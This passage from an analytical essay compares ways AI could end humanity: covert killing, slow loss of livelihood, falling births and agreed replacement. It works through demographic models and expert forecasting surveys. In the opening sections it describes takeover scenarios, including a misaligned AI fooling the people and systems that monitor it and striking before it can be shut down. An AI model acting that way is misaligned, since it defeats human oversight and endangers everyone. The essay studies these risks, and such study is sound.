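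The time for peaceful action can also run out sooner than it seems. Suppose machines' share of essential work doubles every two years, and people can switch the machines off without great hardship until that share reaches half. When machines do an eighth of the work, people have four years left. If a law takes four years to pass and enforce, they have to start on it then, when they still do seven-eighths of the work and few of them see an emergency.

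People fight when they think they might win or have nothing to lose, so violence would be most likely when they have lost most of their peaceful means of resistance but still believe that force could work. In a sudden takeover, this period might be over before anyone noticed, but it could last years if AI displaced people gradually. If the machines then became overwhelmingly strong but kept everyone comfortable, there might be no revolt at all, as in the last years of *AI 2027*.

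Hunger or an obvious threat to life, such as the boiling oceans in Levin's argument, would bring the fighting back. A quiet course can therefore turn violent at the very end, though the fighting might be brief.

Early action has dangers too. A misaligned AI that expects people to shut it down may attack before it is ready, and a country that tries to stop a rival's project by force could start a war. But an AI that attacks too early is more likely to lose, and its failure would be a warning that few people could dismiss. Resistance could therefore make violence more likely but extinction less likely. That might be a good trade for anyone who wants humanity to survive, though not if resistance started a nuclear war.

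### What people would have to miss or accept

| Ending | What people would have to miss | What they would have to accept | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert simultaneous killing | The AI's real aims, and its weapon | AI running laboratories, factories and robots | Perhaps months; about two and a half years after losing control in *AI 2027* |
| Slow loss of livelihood | That their votes and savings are losing their power | Losing work, then influence, then land | Years to decades |
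| Falling births | Nothing | Each generation being smaller than the last | At least a lifetime, probably centuries |
| Agreed replacement | Any manipulation behind their consent | Nobody having children | About 45 years until births become impossible, then until the last person dies |

Detecting a covert killing in time would depend on fewer people than detecting any of the other endings. Most people never see inside an AI company, so the AI would mainly have to fool the people and systems that monitor it. One person might be enough to raise the alarm, as the whistleblower does in *AI 2027*, but others would still have to believe the warning and act on it.

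A slow loss of livelihood would stay quiet only if billions of people went along with it, including those who could see what was happening. They might accept unemployment, and perhaps even a loss of political influence, if they were comfortable, but they would not accept hunger. If the machines kept feeding everyone, the loss of control could remain peaceful indefinitely, but people would still be alive.

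Falling births require much less sacrifice at any one time. Nobody has to give up a job, a vote or a meal, and a couple with one child may already have the family they want. But the decline has to last so long that dozens of governments would have a chance to reverse it, and each new generation could decide to have more children.

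## Could falling births alone bring the population to zero?

In countries with good records, the average number of children women have in their lifetimes has never yet returned to replacement level after falling well below it. If births per woman fell that low everywhere and never recovered, humanity would eventually die out without anybody being killed. This would take centuries, even if women everywhere had as few children as women in the countries with the lowest birth rates do today.

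### Counting generations

Replacement fertility is about 2.1 instead of 2 because parents have roughly 105 boys for every 100 girls, and a few children die young. If women have F children on average, each generation is F ÷ 2.1 times as large as the last. After g generations, the population is therefore:

starting population × (F ÷ 2.1)ᵍ

This number keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the calculation needs a cutoff. *Living on the edge*, a study of how the Neanderthals may have died out, treats a population as extinct once it falls below 5,000. That cutoff may be too high for modern people, since Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could revive the species, but it is good enough for a rough estimate.

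Suppose a generation lasts 30 years and the world starts with 8.2 billion people. If women everywhere had 1.6 children, the population would fall below 5,000 after 53 generations, or about 1,600 years:

8.2 billion × (1.6 ÷ 2.1)⁵³ ≈ 4,500 people

If they had only 0.8 children, it would take 15 generations, or 450 years:

8.2 billion × (0.8 ÷ 2.1)¹⁵ ≈ 4,200 people

| Children per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Years to reach 100 million | Years to reach 5,000 |
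|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 860 | 2,800 |
| 1.6 | 76% | 490 | 1,600 |
| 1.3 | 62% | 280 | 900 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 140 | 450 |

The same formula can test Subhash Kak's forecast that the population could fall to 100 million by 2300, which is 274 years, or about nine generations, away. To shrink that much by then, the world would have to average about 1.3 children per woman from now on. The current average is a little above 2 (Geruso and Spears, 2026, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*). Kak's later date of 2380 would require an average of about 1.45, also starting now.

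### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't account for people's ages. Most people who will become parents in the next 25 years are already alive, and there are so many of them that the population can keep growing for decades after women start having an average of fewer than 2.1 children. The number of babies born each year peaked in the 2010s, but the United Nations doesn't expect the population to peak until the 2080s.

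It also doesn't account for longer lives. If people lived to 120 instead of 80, the population would be about 50% larger for the same number of births. But this increase would happen only once, and the decline would then continue at the same rate. At 1.6 children per woman, it would delay extinction by about 45 years.

Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, account for both. They follow the UN's projection to 2100, then assume that each country's fertility rate changes by 3% every five years until it reaches a chosen level, and that life expectancy rises to 100.

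If that level is 1.2, the current average for East Asia, the world still has a billion people in 2340 and 500 million in 2380. By then the population is halving every 40 years. At that pace it would reach 100 million in the 2470s, about 170 years after Kak's earlier date and 90 years after his later one. Raising life expectancy to 120 makes little difference.

Kak's forecast would therefore hold only if births fell much faster than these projections assume. South Korea has even fewer than 1.2 children per woman, but the whole world would have to reach a similar rate soon.

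### Why the decline might continue

Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, want people who care about the far future to take the risk from falling births more seriously. In *With a Whimper*, a 2023 draft chapter, they estimate that if the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion have lived so far, so four-fifths of all human lives would already have begun.

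Births would fall from about 140 million a year to 10 million a year in 2445. They would reach that level in 2660 at 1.8 children per woman, and in 2280 at 1.2. Geruso and Spears chose 10 million as an arbitrary marker of a world that might struggle to maintain a complex economy.

They don't expect falling births alone to bring the population to zero, but they worry that a population of a few million, or even a few hundred million, might not survive a disaster that billions of people could withstand. Falling births would then have helped cause extinction, though the disaster itself could be as violent as any other.

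They expect low fertility to last mainly because no country has yet recovered from it. They count the children women have over their whole lives, which is more reliable than the yearly rate because that rate also drops when women only postpone having children. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), a summary of their later paper, reports that in 24 countries, women born in at least one year averaged fewer than 1.9 children, and that women born later did not get back to 2.1 in any of those countries.

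Governments have tried to raise birth rates, sometimes brutally. Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get. The yearly birth rate rose briefly, but women didn't have more children over their lifetimes.

Geruso and Spears also dispute the idea that fertility will naturally settle at replacement. They know of no force that would hold a population's average at two children, since nobody chooses that average and couples decide only how many children to have themselves. Japan's fertility has been below replacement for about 50 years. In a forecast they cite, Raftery and Ševčíková give a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2300.

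Other demographers also see little sign of a recovery. According to IIASA, a research institute in Austria, Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois find no evidence in the data that fertility will rebound as countries develop. They are less worried than Geruso and Spears, and think low fertility can be sustainable and even good for the economy. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) notes that fertility has fallen further in many countries that were already below replacement a decade ago.

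This is good evidence about the coming decades, but much weaker about the next fifteen generations. The 24 countries aren't independent tests, because their birth rates fell in the same period and for some of the same reasons, such as better contraception and more education for women. Most have had low fertility for only a generation or two. In 1800, birth rates offered just as little evidence that people would ever stop having large families.

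Even a late recovery in births could still prevent extinction. Spears and his co-authors calculate that if fertility began to return to replacement level in 2125, the population would settle at about 8 billion. If the return began in 2175, the population would settle at between 2 and 4 billion.

### Why large families might take over

A world average hides differences between groups, and these matter more as time passes. Suppose that one person in a thousand belongs to a group whose women have three children each, and that all the children stay in the group and keep up that birth rate. Women outside the group have 1.5 children each. The group grows by 43% each generation while the rest of the population shrinks by 29%. After ten generations, or 300 years, there are about 290 million people in the group and 280 million outside it. The world's population has fallen by more than 90%, but it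 grows from then on.

Several researchers have built models around this idea. They disagree about what children inherit from their parents and how reliably they inherit it.

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) treats small families as a lifestyle that people can copy from one another. According to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016), the model separates the lifestyle people adopt from the preference they inherit. At the start, 80% of people would prefer a small family, whether or not they know it. When these people see others living that way, they do the same, and births fall quickly. The other 20% keep having large families and pass on their preference, so their descendants eventually outnumber everyone else and births recover.

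In another version of the model, new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing, and children can have different preferences from their parents. A family that resisted one lifestyle may adopt the next. Births can stay low in this version, but only if new lifestyles keep appearing quickly.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, rely on genes instead. Studies of twins and families suggest that genetic differences explain 20–40% of the variation in how many children people have in modern societies. Collins and Page use 30%, and a standard formula from animal breeding:

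change in one generation = 0.3 × (average size of the family children grow up in − average number of children per woman)

The term in brackets is positive because large families produce more of the next generation. If one woman has four children and another has none, the average is two, but every child grows up in a family of four. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which means that children grow up in families with, on average, exactly one more child than the average woman has. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation. A country at 1.6 would reach 1.9 after one generation and 2.2 after two.

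In Collins and Page's simulation, the world average in 2100 is 2.21 births per woman, compared with 1.82 if they leave out inheritance. The population reaches 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion and is still growing. These results assume that nothing new lowers births. They acknowledge that something might, and mention robots, AI, and virtual reality so attractive that it changes how people relate to each other.

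Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, model parents who choose how many children to have and how much effort to put into passing on their identity. Using American and worldwide data, they find that groups that have large families and retain most of their children as members make up a growing share of the population. They conclude that extinction is unlikely even if fertility is below replacement in every country. In their model, religious communities drive most of the growth, and Islam becomes the largest religious tradition over ten generations.

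In the model, the population grows when Americans are grouped by religion but shrinks when they are grouped by race. The two groupings also use different measures of fertility. The religious figures come from women who have finished having children, so they miss much of the recent fall in births. The model is therefore a poor forecast of when growth would return, but it still gives a reason not to treat everyone as average.

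### Children who leave

Large families can take over only if enough of the children go on to have large families themselves. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show how a group with high fertility can still shrink. If nobody joins the group from outside, it shrinks whenever:

share of children who stay × (F ÷ 2.1) < 1

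A group whose women have three children each must keep at least 70% of those children as members to avoid shrinking. If it keeps only 60%, each generation is about 14% smaller than the last.

A group may also gain members from outside, but this may not be enough to keep the total population from shrinking. In one of Arenberg's examples, women in the large-family group have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80% of the children stay. Other women have 0.33 daughters, and a quarter of their children join the large-family group. By my calculation, the total population still shrinks by about 1.3% each generation, which means it takes more than 1,500 years to halve. The example is therefore a much better argument against renewed growth than for extinction.

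Arenberg and colleagues also have evidence that large families are getting smaller. The number of children women had by age 30 was falling in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they compared. In India it fell in all 16 groups they looked at, whether Muslim or not, urban or rural, and educated or not. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but the number fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

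Collins and Page's model implies that inheritance should have been pushing fertility up in rich countries for decades, but fertility has mostly fallen. The model could still be right, because something else probably pushed fertility down harder, but it is unclear whether that other influence will stop.

It is also unclear whether family size is becoming more strongly inherited. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France the link between parents' and children's family sizes has weakened, especially among people born since the mid-1950s. Most earlier studies of rich countries found the link stable or growing. Even a strong link might take a long time to affect the world's population. In simulations by Warren, cited by Geruso and Spears, a small group with very high fertility needs about seven centuries to have a major effect.

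Arenberg's argument shows that the population could keep falling for a very long time. Extinction is a much stronger claim, because it requires every group to fail the test, including the strictest. The Amish have roughly six children per woman and keep perhaps 85% of them:

0.85 × (6 ÷ 2.1) ≈ 2.4

At that rate they more than double every generation. Geruso and Spears reasonably ask how such a group would stay so disciplined with hundreds of millions of members, and where they would all live. The group might well change as it grew, but a few hundred thousand people who replaced themselves would be enough to prevent extinction.

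### The figure of 2.7

*Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) puts the fertility needed to avoid extinction at about 2.7 children per woman, above the usual figure of 2.1. If this applied to whole countries, almost every rich country would be heading for extinction, and so would some countries that are still growing.

The 2.7 figure describes the descendants of one woman. Cuaresma's team gave each woman a random number of children, each equally likely to be a boy or a girl. A line died out if a generation had no males or no females. A woman who would have two children on average might by chance have none, or two sons, and her line could end. The team found that a line is practically certain to end if women average fewer than 2.7 children.

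The threshold is so high partly because of an odd assumption about partners. The same figure results if a woman's daughters can have children only when she also has at least one son. At 2.7 children, she has 1.35 daughters on average and a 74% chance of having a son:

1.35 × 0.74 ≈ 1

She therefore just replaces herself. Real people mostly find partners outside their own families, so a daughter without brothers can still become a mother.

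The study's simulations also cast doubt on calling 2.7 a limit for a population. At 2.1 children per woman, 94 of 100 family lines died out within 20 generations, but the other six kept growing. Similarly, most surnames eventually disappear, even in a country with a stable population, while a few become very common.

Luck matters much less in a large population because good and bad luck cancel out. Suppose each woman has 2.1 children on average, with the same random variation as in the study. Ten women would typically have 21 children, give or take five, so the group could easily grow or shrink by a fifth in one generation. A billion women would have 2.1 billion, give or take about 46,000, or 0.002%.

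Cuaresma and colleagues acknowledge that large countries face no immediate danger. Their result would matter at the very end of a decline, or for a small isolated community after a catastrophe. If a group had only ten babies in a generation, the chance that all were the same sex would be about one in 500. Diseases, accidents and quarrels would probably be a bigger threat. By the formula, a population of 5,000 with 1.6 children per woman would take more than 900 further years to shrink to one person, but chance events would probably end it sooner.

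### How AI could reverse the decline

AI might change birth rates long before the population got that small. If women still had to have their children by their mid-forties, longer lives would only delay the decline. But if AI also helped medicine slow ageing in the ovaries, someone who had one child at 38 and wanted another could have it at 60. Many people have fewer children than they want, so this could raise the average number of children per woman even if nobody's wishes changed.

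If medicine stopped ageing completely, the population would shrink slowly, even without any births. People would still die in accidents, but if accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, half of those alive today would still be alive in about 1,400 years.

Cheap childcare could also raise births. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* reports that, in the countries with the best data, childlessness explains only 37% of the fall in births between women born in 1956 and those born in 1976. In India, it explains 9% of the difference between districts with high and low fertility. Most of the decline comes from parents having fewer children. A robot that could cook, clean and get up at night might persuade some of them to have another child. AI companions might add to childlessness, so far the smaller cause, by keeping people from finding a partner.

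Artificial wombs would make the biggest difference, because births would no longer depend on women being willing to go through pregnancy. If a government produced a million children a year this way and each lived to 80, it could maintain a population of 80 million. It would need people or machines to raise the children, and many people would find the idea horrifying. But a single country that did this could prevent extinction even if nobody else had children.

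Geruso and Spears doubt that anyone can be confident of having artificial wombs and robot nannies within 300 years, because a shrinking population would have fewer scientists and engineers to invent them. This objection to relying on such technology is weaker now than it was in 2023, because AI does a growing share of research. If AI can replace human researchers, progress will depend less on how many people are born.

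### How AI could prolong it

AI could also keep births low by continually introducing the new lifestyles that Kolk's model requires. Smartphones may have brought one such lifestyle, and AI companions may bring another. AI could design new entertainments faster than any human company and adapt them to people who had ignored the earlier ones. In that case, the descendants of those who resisted would soon have fewer children too.

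AI might also draw people away from the communities that now resist falling births. A teenager in a strict religious group could talk privately with a patient, well-informed AI that answered questions her parents wouldn't. Companies wouldn't need to target her faith, because they would want her as a customer like anyone else. But a group with three children per woman would shrink only if more than 30% of them left, and a group with six could lose almost two-thirds without shrinking. To shrink such groups, AI would therefore have to be far more attractive than anything that now tempts the Amish, or also persuade those who stayed to have fewer children.

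Groups that ban the devices AI runs on would be the hardest to reach. Their bans might not hold if everyone they traded with relied on AI, but one community that kept its ban would be enough to stop the population from falling to zero.

AI could also remove some of the pressure to raise the birth rate. If the world settled at 1.2 children per woman, Spears and his co-authors project about three people over 65 for every two of working age, which is three times Japan's ratio in 2019. Such a society might have to neglect its old people or find some way to have more children, unless capable robots allowed it to look after everyone while its population kept shrinking.

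Low fertility depends on contraceptives, schools, careers and other things that a few thousand people couldn't maintain on their own. They would probably return to farming and larger families. But if machines kept the factories, hospitals and entertainment running, a tiny population could live as comfortably as people do now and still have too few children to replace itself. This may be the most plausible way for falling births to bring humanity close to zero. It depends on AI that can run an economy without people and still serves them, whether by choice or under instruction.

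### Centuries of decline, decades of AI

Even the fastest example here takes 450 years. People who expect AI to advance slowly think in much shorter periods. Timothy Lee's median estimate for AI that can survive without people is fifty years. The UN projects that the world's population will still be growing then.

If powerful AI arrives within that time, billions of people will still be alive. AI may kill them, take control from them, or help them have the children they want, and any of these would matter more than the birth rates of the 2020s. Falling births alone could end humanity only if AI left people alive and free to have children for at least fifteen generations, and no lasting community chose to have enough children to sustain itself.

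## What forecasts say about the form of an ending

Surveys about AI and the end of humanity usually ask how likely it is, not how it would happen. Many also combine extinction and disempowerment in a single question, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone may give the same answer as someone who expects people to live on in comfort without any power.

### One number for two outcomes

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%.

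The respondents' comments show how differently they read the question. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought that might not be bad. Another thought full extinction was hard to achieve and would mostly happen indirectly, for example through a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. A third wouldn't count a future in which people deliberately handed power to a successor that kept many of their values.

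Suppose one person gives extinction a 20% chance and disempowerment without extinction 5%, while another gives 5% and 20%. If asked for the chance that either happens, both would answer 25%, even though they disagree about which is more likely.

The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, used similar wording, and the median answer was 5%. Another group of researchers was asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it.

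*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses the merged question. It reports that 241 language models from 33 developers typically answered about 10%. This is hardly independent evidence, since the models learned from text in which people argue about these same numbers.

### A survey that asked how

The most direct evidence is from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. For their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then to estimate how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

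- A single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AIs that have accidentally learned to seek influence fail catastrophically, and people die out or permanently lose all influence.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- People fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without AI.
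- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

The second scenario is the abrupt failure in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, and the third is the slow one. Researchers could also assign some probability to "other scenarios".

The median answers for the five scenarios ranged from 10% to 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The slow loss of influence had a slightly higher mean answer, at 18%, than either of the two abrupt AI scenarios, at 16% each.

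These averages are similar, but the researchers disagreed widely. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher, while 64% of researchers gave three or more scenarios at most 10% each. They also weren't confident in their answers. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair dice roll).

Of the researchers, 69% said they thought the scenario of a single hostile AI was less likely than they did when they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that some may have come to expect another disaster to happen first.

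The scenarios only loosely match the three meanings of "quiet". Only war has to involve a visible struggle. The hostile AI could win in secret or after a long fight, and people could lose their influence slowly without anybody dying. The slow scenario also excludes cases that end in one of the two abrupt scenarios. If people spent thirty years handing everything to machines and the machines then turned on them, the researchers surveyed were supposed to count that as abrupt. The survey may therefore understate how many of them expected a slow beginning.

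None of the five scenarios involves falling births or humans agreeing to be replaced. Some researchers may have had these in mind when they chose "other scenarios", but most of the alternatives they described had never been written up publicly.

Later studies address the form of an ending less directly. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from the time of GPT-4, the experts most often described a takeover by misaligned AI. Some put more emphasis on gradual disempowerment, extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions.

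*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who each chose the three kinds of AI risk that most worried them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 26.8%, but 23.5% chose the concentration of power and 21.6% the loss of a shared sense of reality. These experts therefore worried about the quieter dangers almost as much as the violent ones, at least over those five years. Probably few of them were thinking mainly of extinction, since the study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", according to the summary *Prioritizing risks from AI*.

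### Deaths within five years

Forecasting tournaments need outcomes that a judge can check, so they usually count deaths. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, had 169 participants. About half were experts on various risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

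| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

The last column is a rough calculation, because it divides one median by another and assumes any extinction would also be a catastrophe. Still, it suggests that both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors, at least until 2100. Like RAND's team, the sceptics among them pointed to the millions of people who live in remote places. Others answered that an AI might make the whole planet uninhabitable, for example by cooling it to suit machines.

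The five-year rule suits wars, plagues and massacres, but it would miss a childless ending, since AI would not have killed anyone. Such an ending would also not count as extinction by 2100, because if no children were born after 2026, perhaps a billion people would still be alive in 2100, all at least 73 years old.

A slow loss of livelihood would count only if people began to die quickly. Critch and Tsimerman's story would qualify, because most people starve within a few years. But suppose AI caused the deaths of 10% of the population every five years, just short of the threshold, and births replaced only those who died of other causes. After 136 of these periods, or 680 years, the population would be:

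8.2 billion × 0.9¹³⁶ ≈ 4,900 people

Under the tournament's definitions, humanity would have gone extinct without a catastrophe. If machines took all power but kept people fed, neither definition would apply.

The Forecasting Research Institute still uses the five-year rule. For its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts considered two scenarios in May and June. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI could by then match or beat the best people at both mental and physical work.

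Some of the panel's other answers bear on whether there would be a warning. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or AI errors in critical infrastructure. Some thought such events would lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. But a costly software failure would also count as such an event, and people might learn nothing about takeovers from it.

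The panel also considered some changes that could happen without anyone dying. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress was rapid, two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 68.4% of experts expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. These forecasts are signs of concern about the slow endings, but neither change would necessarily end humanity, because a dictatorship can be overthrown and lonely people may still have children.

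### What sceptics expect after 2100

Forecasters who think AI is unlikely to end humanity this century may still expect it to go badly later. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describe a follow-up to the tournament with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading, forecasting and debating. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

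For this question, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. A rich, permanent dictatorship would not count, though Ord would call it an existential catastrophe.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included AI causing extinction, halving the population, or lowering people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10.

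| When a bad outcome happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each one is a separate median.)

The table shows when something bad would happen, not how long it would take, so it doesn't show that the sceptics expect a slow ending. The third row would include both a massacre in 2600 that lasted an afternoon and centuries of misery in which nobody was killed.

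Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and one said that even a hostile superintelligence would need a long time to kill everyone. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median member of the worried group expected this in 2045. Some participants didn't think this would necessarily be bad.

Sceptics considered some futures more likely than catastrophe, including one in which people and AI gradually merge. Rosenberg and colleagues note that this doesn't fit neatly into their questions, so a forecaster who expected it could still give a very low answer, even if nobody was biologically human by the end.

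The study also asked who or what would cause extinction by 2100. The worried group's medians were 12% for an AI acting intentionally, 3% for an AI acting unintentionally and 0.5% for people misusing AI. About three-quarters of their total therefore came from deliberate killing by AI. That ending would not be quiet in the sense of being free of mass killing, but it might still take everyone by surprise. The sceptics' largest figure was 0.03%, for misuse by people.

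These are some of the clearest forecasts about the cause of extinction, but they come from very few people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* didn't establish which detailed stories the participants believed, and leaves that question for future research.

### Small groups and no track record

In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so one person who changes their mind can move it. Clarke's 75 replies are a better sample, but they came from researchers who had chosen to work on AI safety or governance and were probably more worried than most. Critics similarly complained that the organisers of the 2026 survey of safety leaders had invited many people with similar views and recommended essays arguing for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans. Of the 59 respondents, 43 then said this work deserved more resources.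 The organisers agreed that they had invited many like-minded people but thought that many respondents had answered before reading the essays.

Survey respondents may also hold back their real opinions. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one researcher recalls feeling odd in an August 2020 survey, apparently Clarke's, about giving 65% to things that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%. This researcher answered honestly anyway, but others may not have.

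Superforecasters are less likely to have chosen their careers because of AI risk, and others can check their record. But that record covers short-range questions, and their first results on AI were poor. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the tournament's superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to doubt them on whether an AI could reach every island, which depends more on geography and logistics.

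Nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The superforecasters who did best at this put extinction at 0.088% and catastrophe at 1.82%, making extinction about a twentieth as likely. But superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so the top scorers may have done well because they knew their colleagues.

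Greenblatt and Levin separate the outcomes more carefully than most of these surveys do, but each gives only one person's judgement. A larger survey of experts could include separate questions on whether AI would kill people, whether people would know in advance, and how long the ending would take. The answers would at least show what experts expect, although they have no past human extinctions to learn from.
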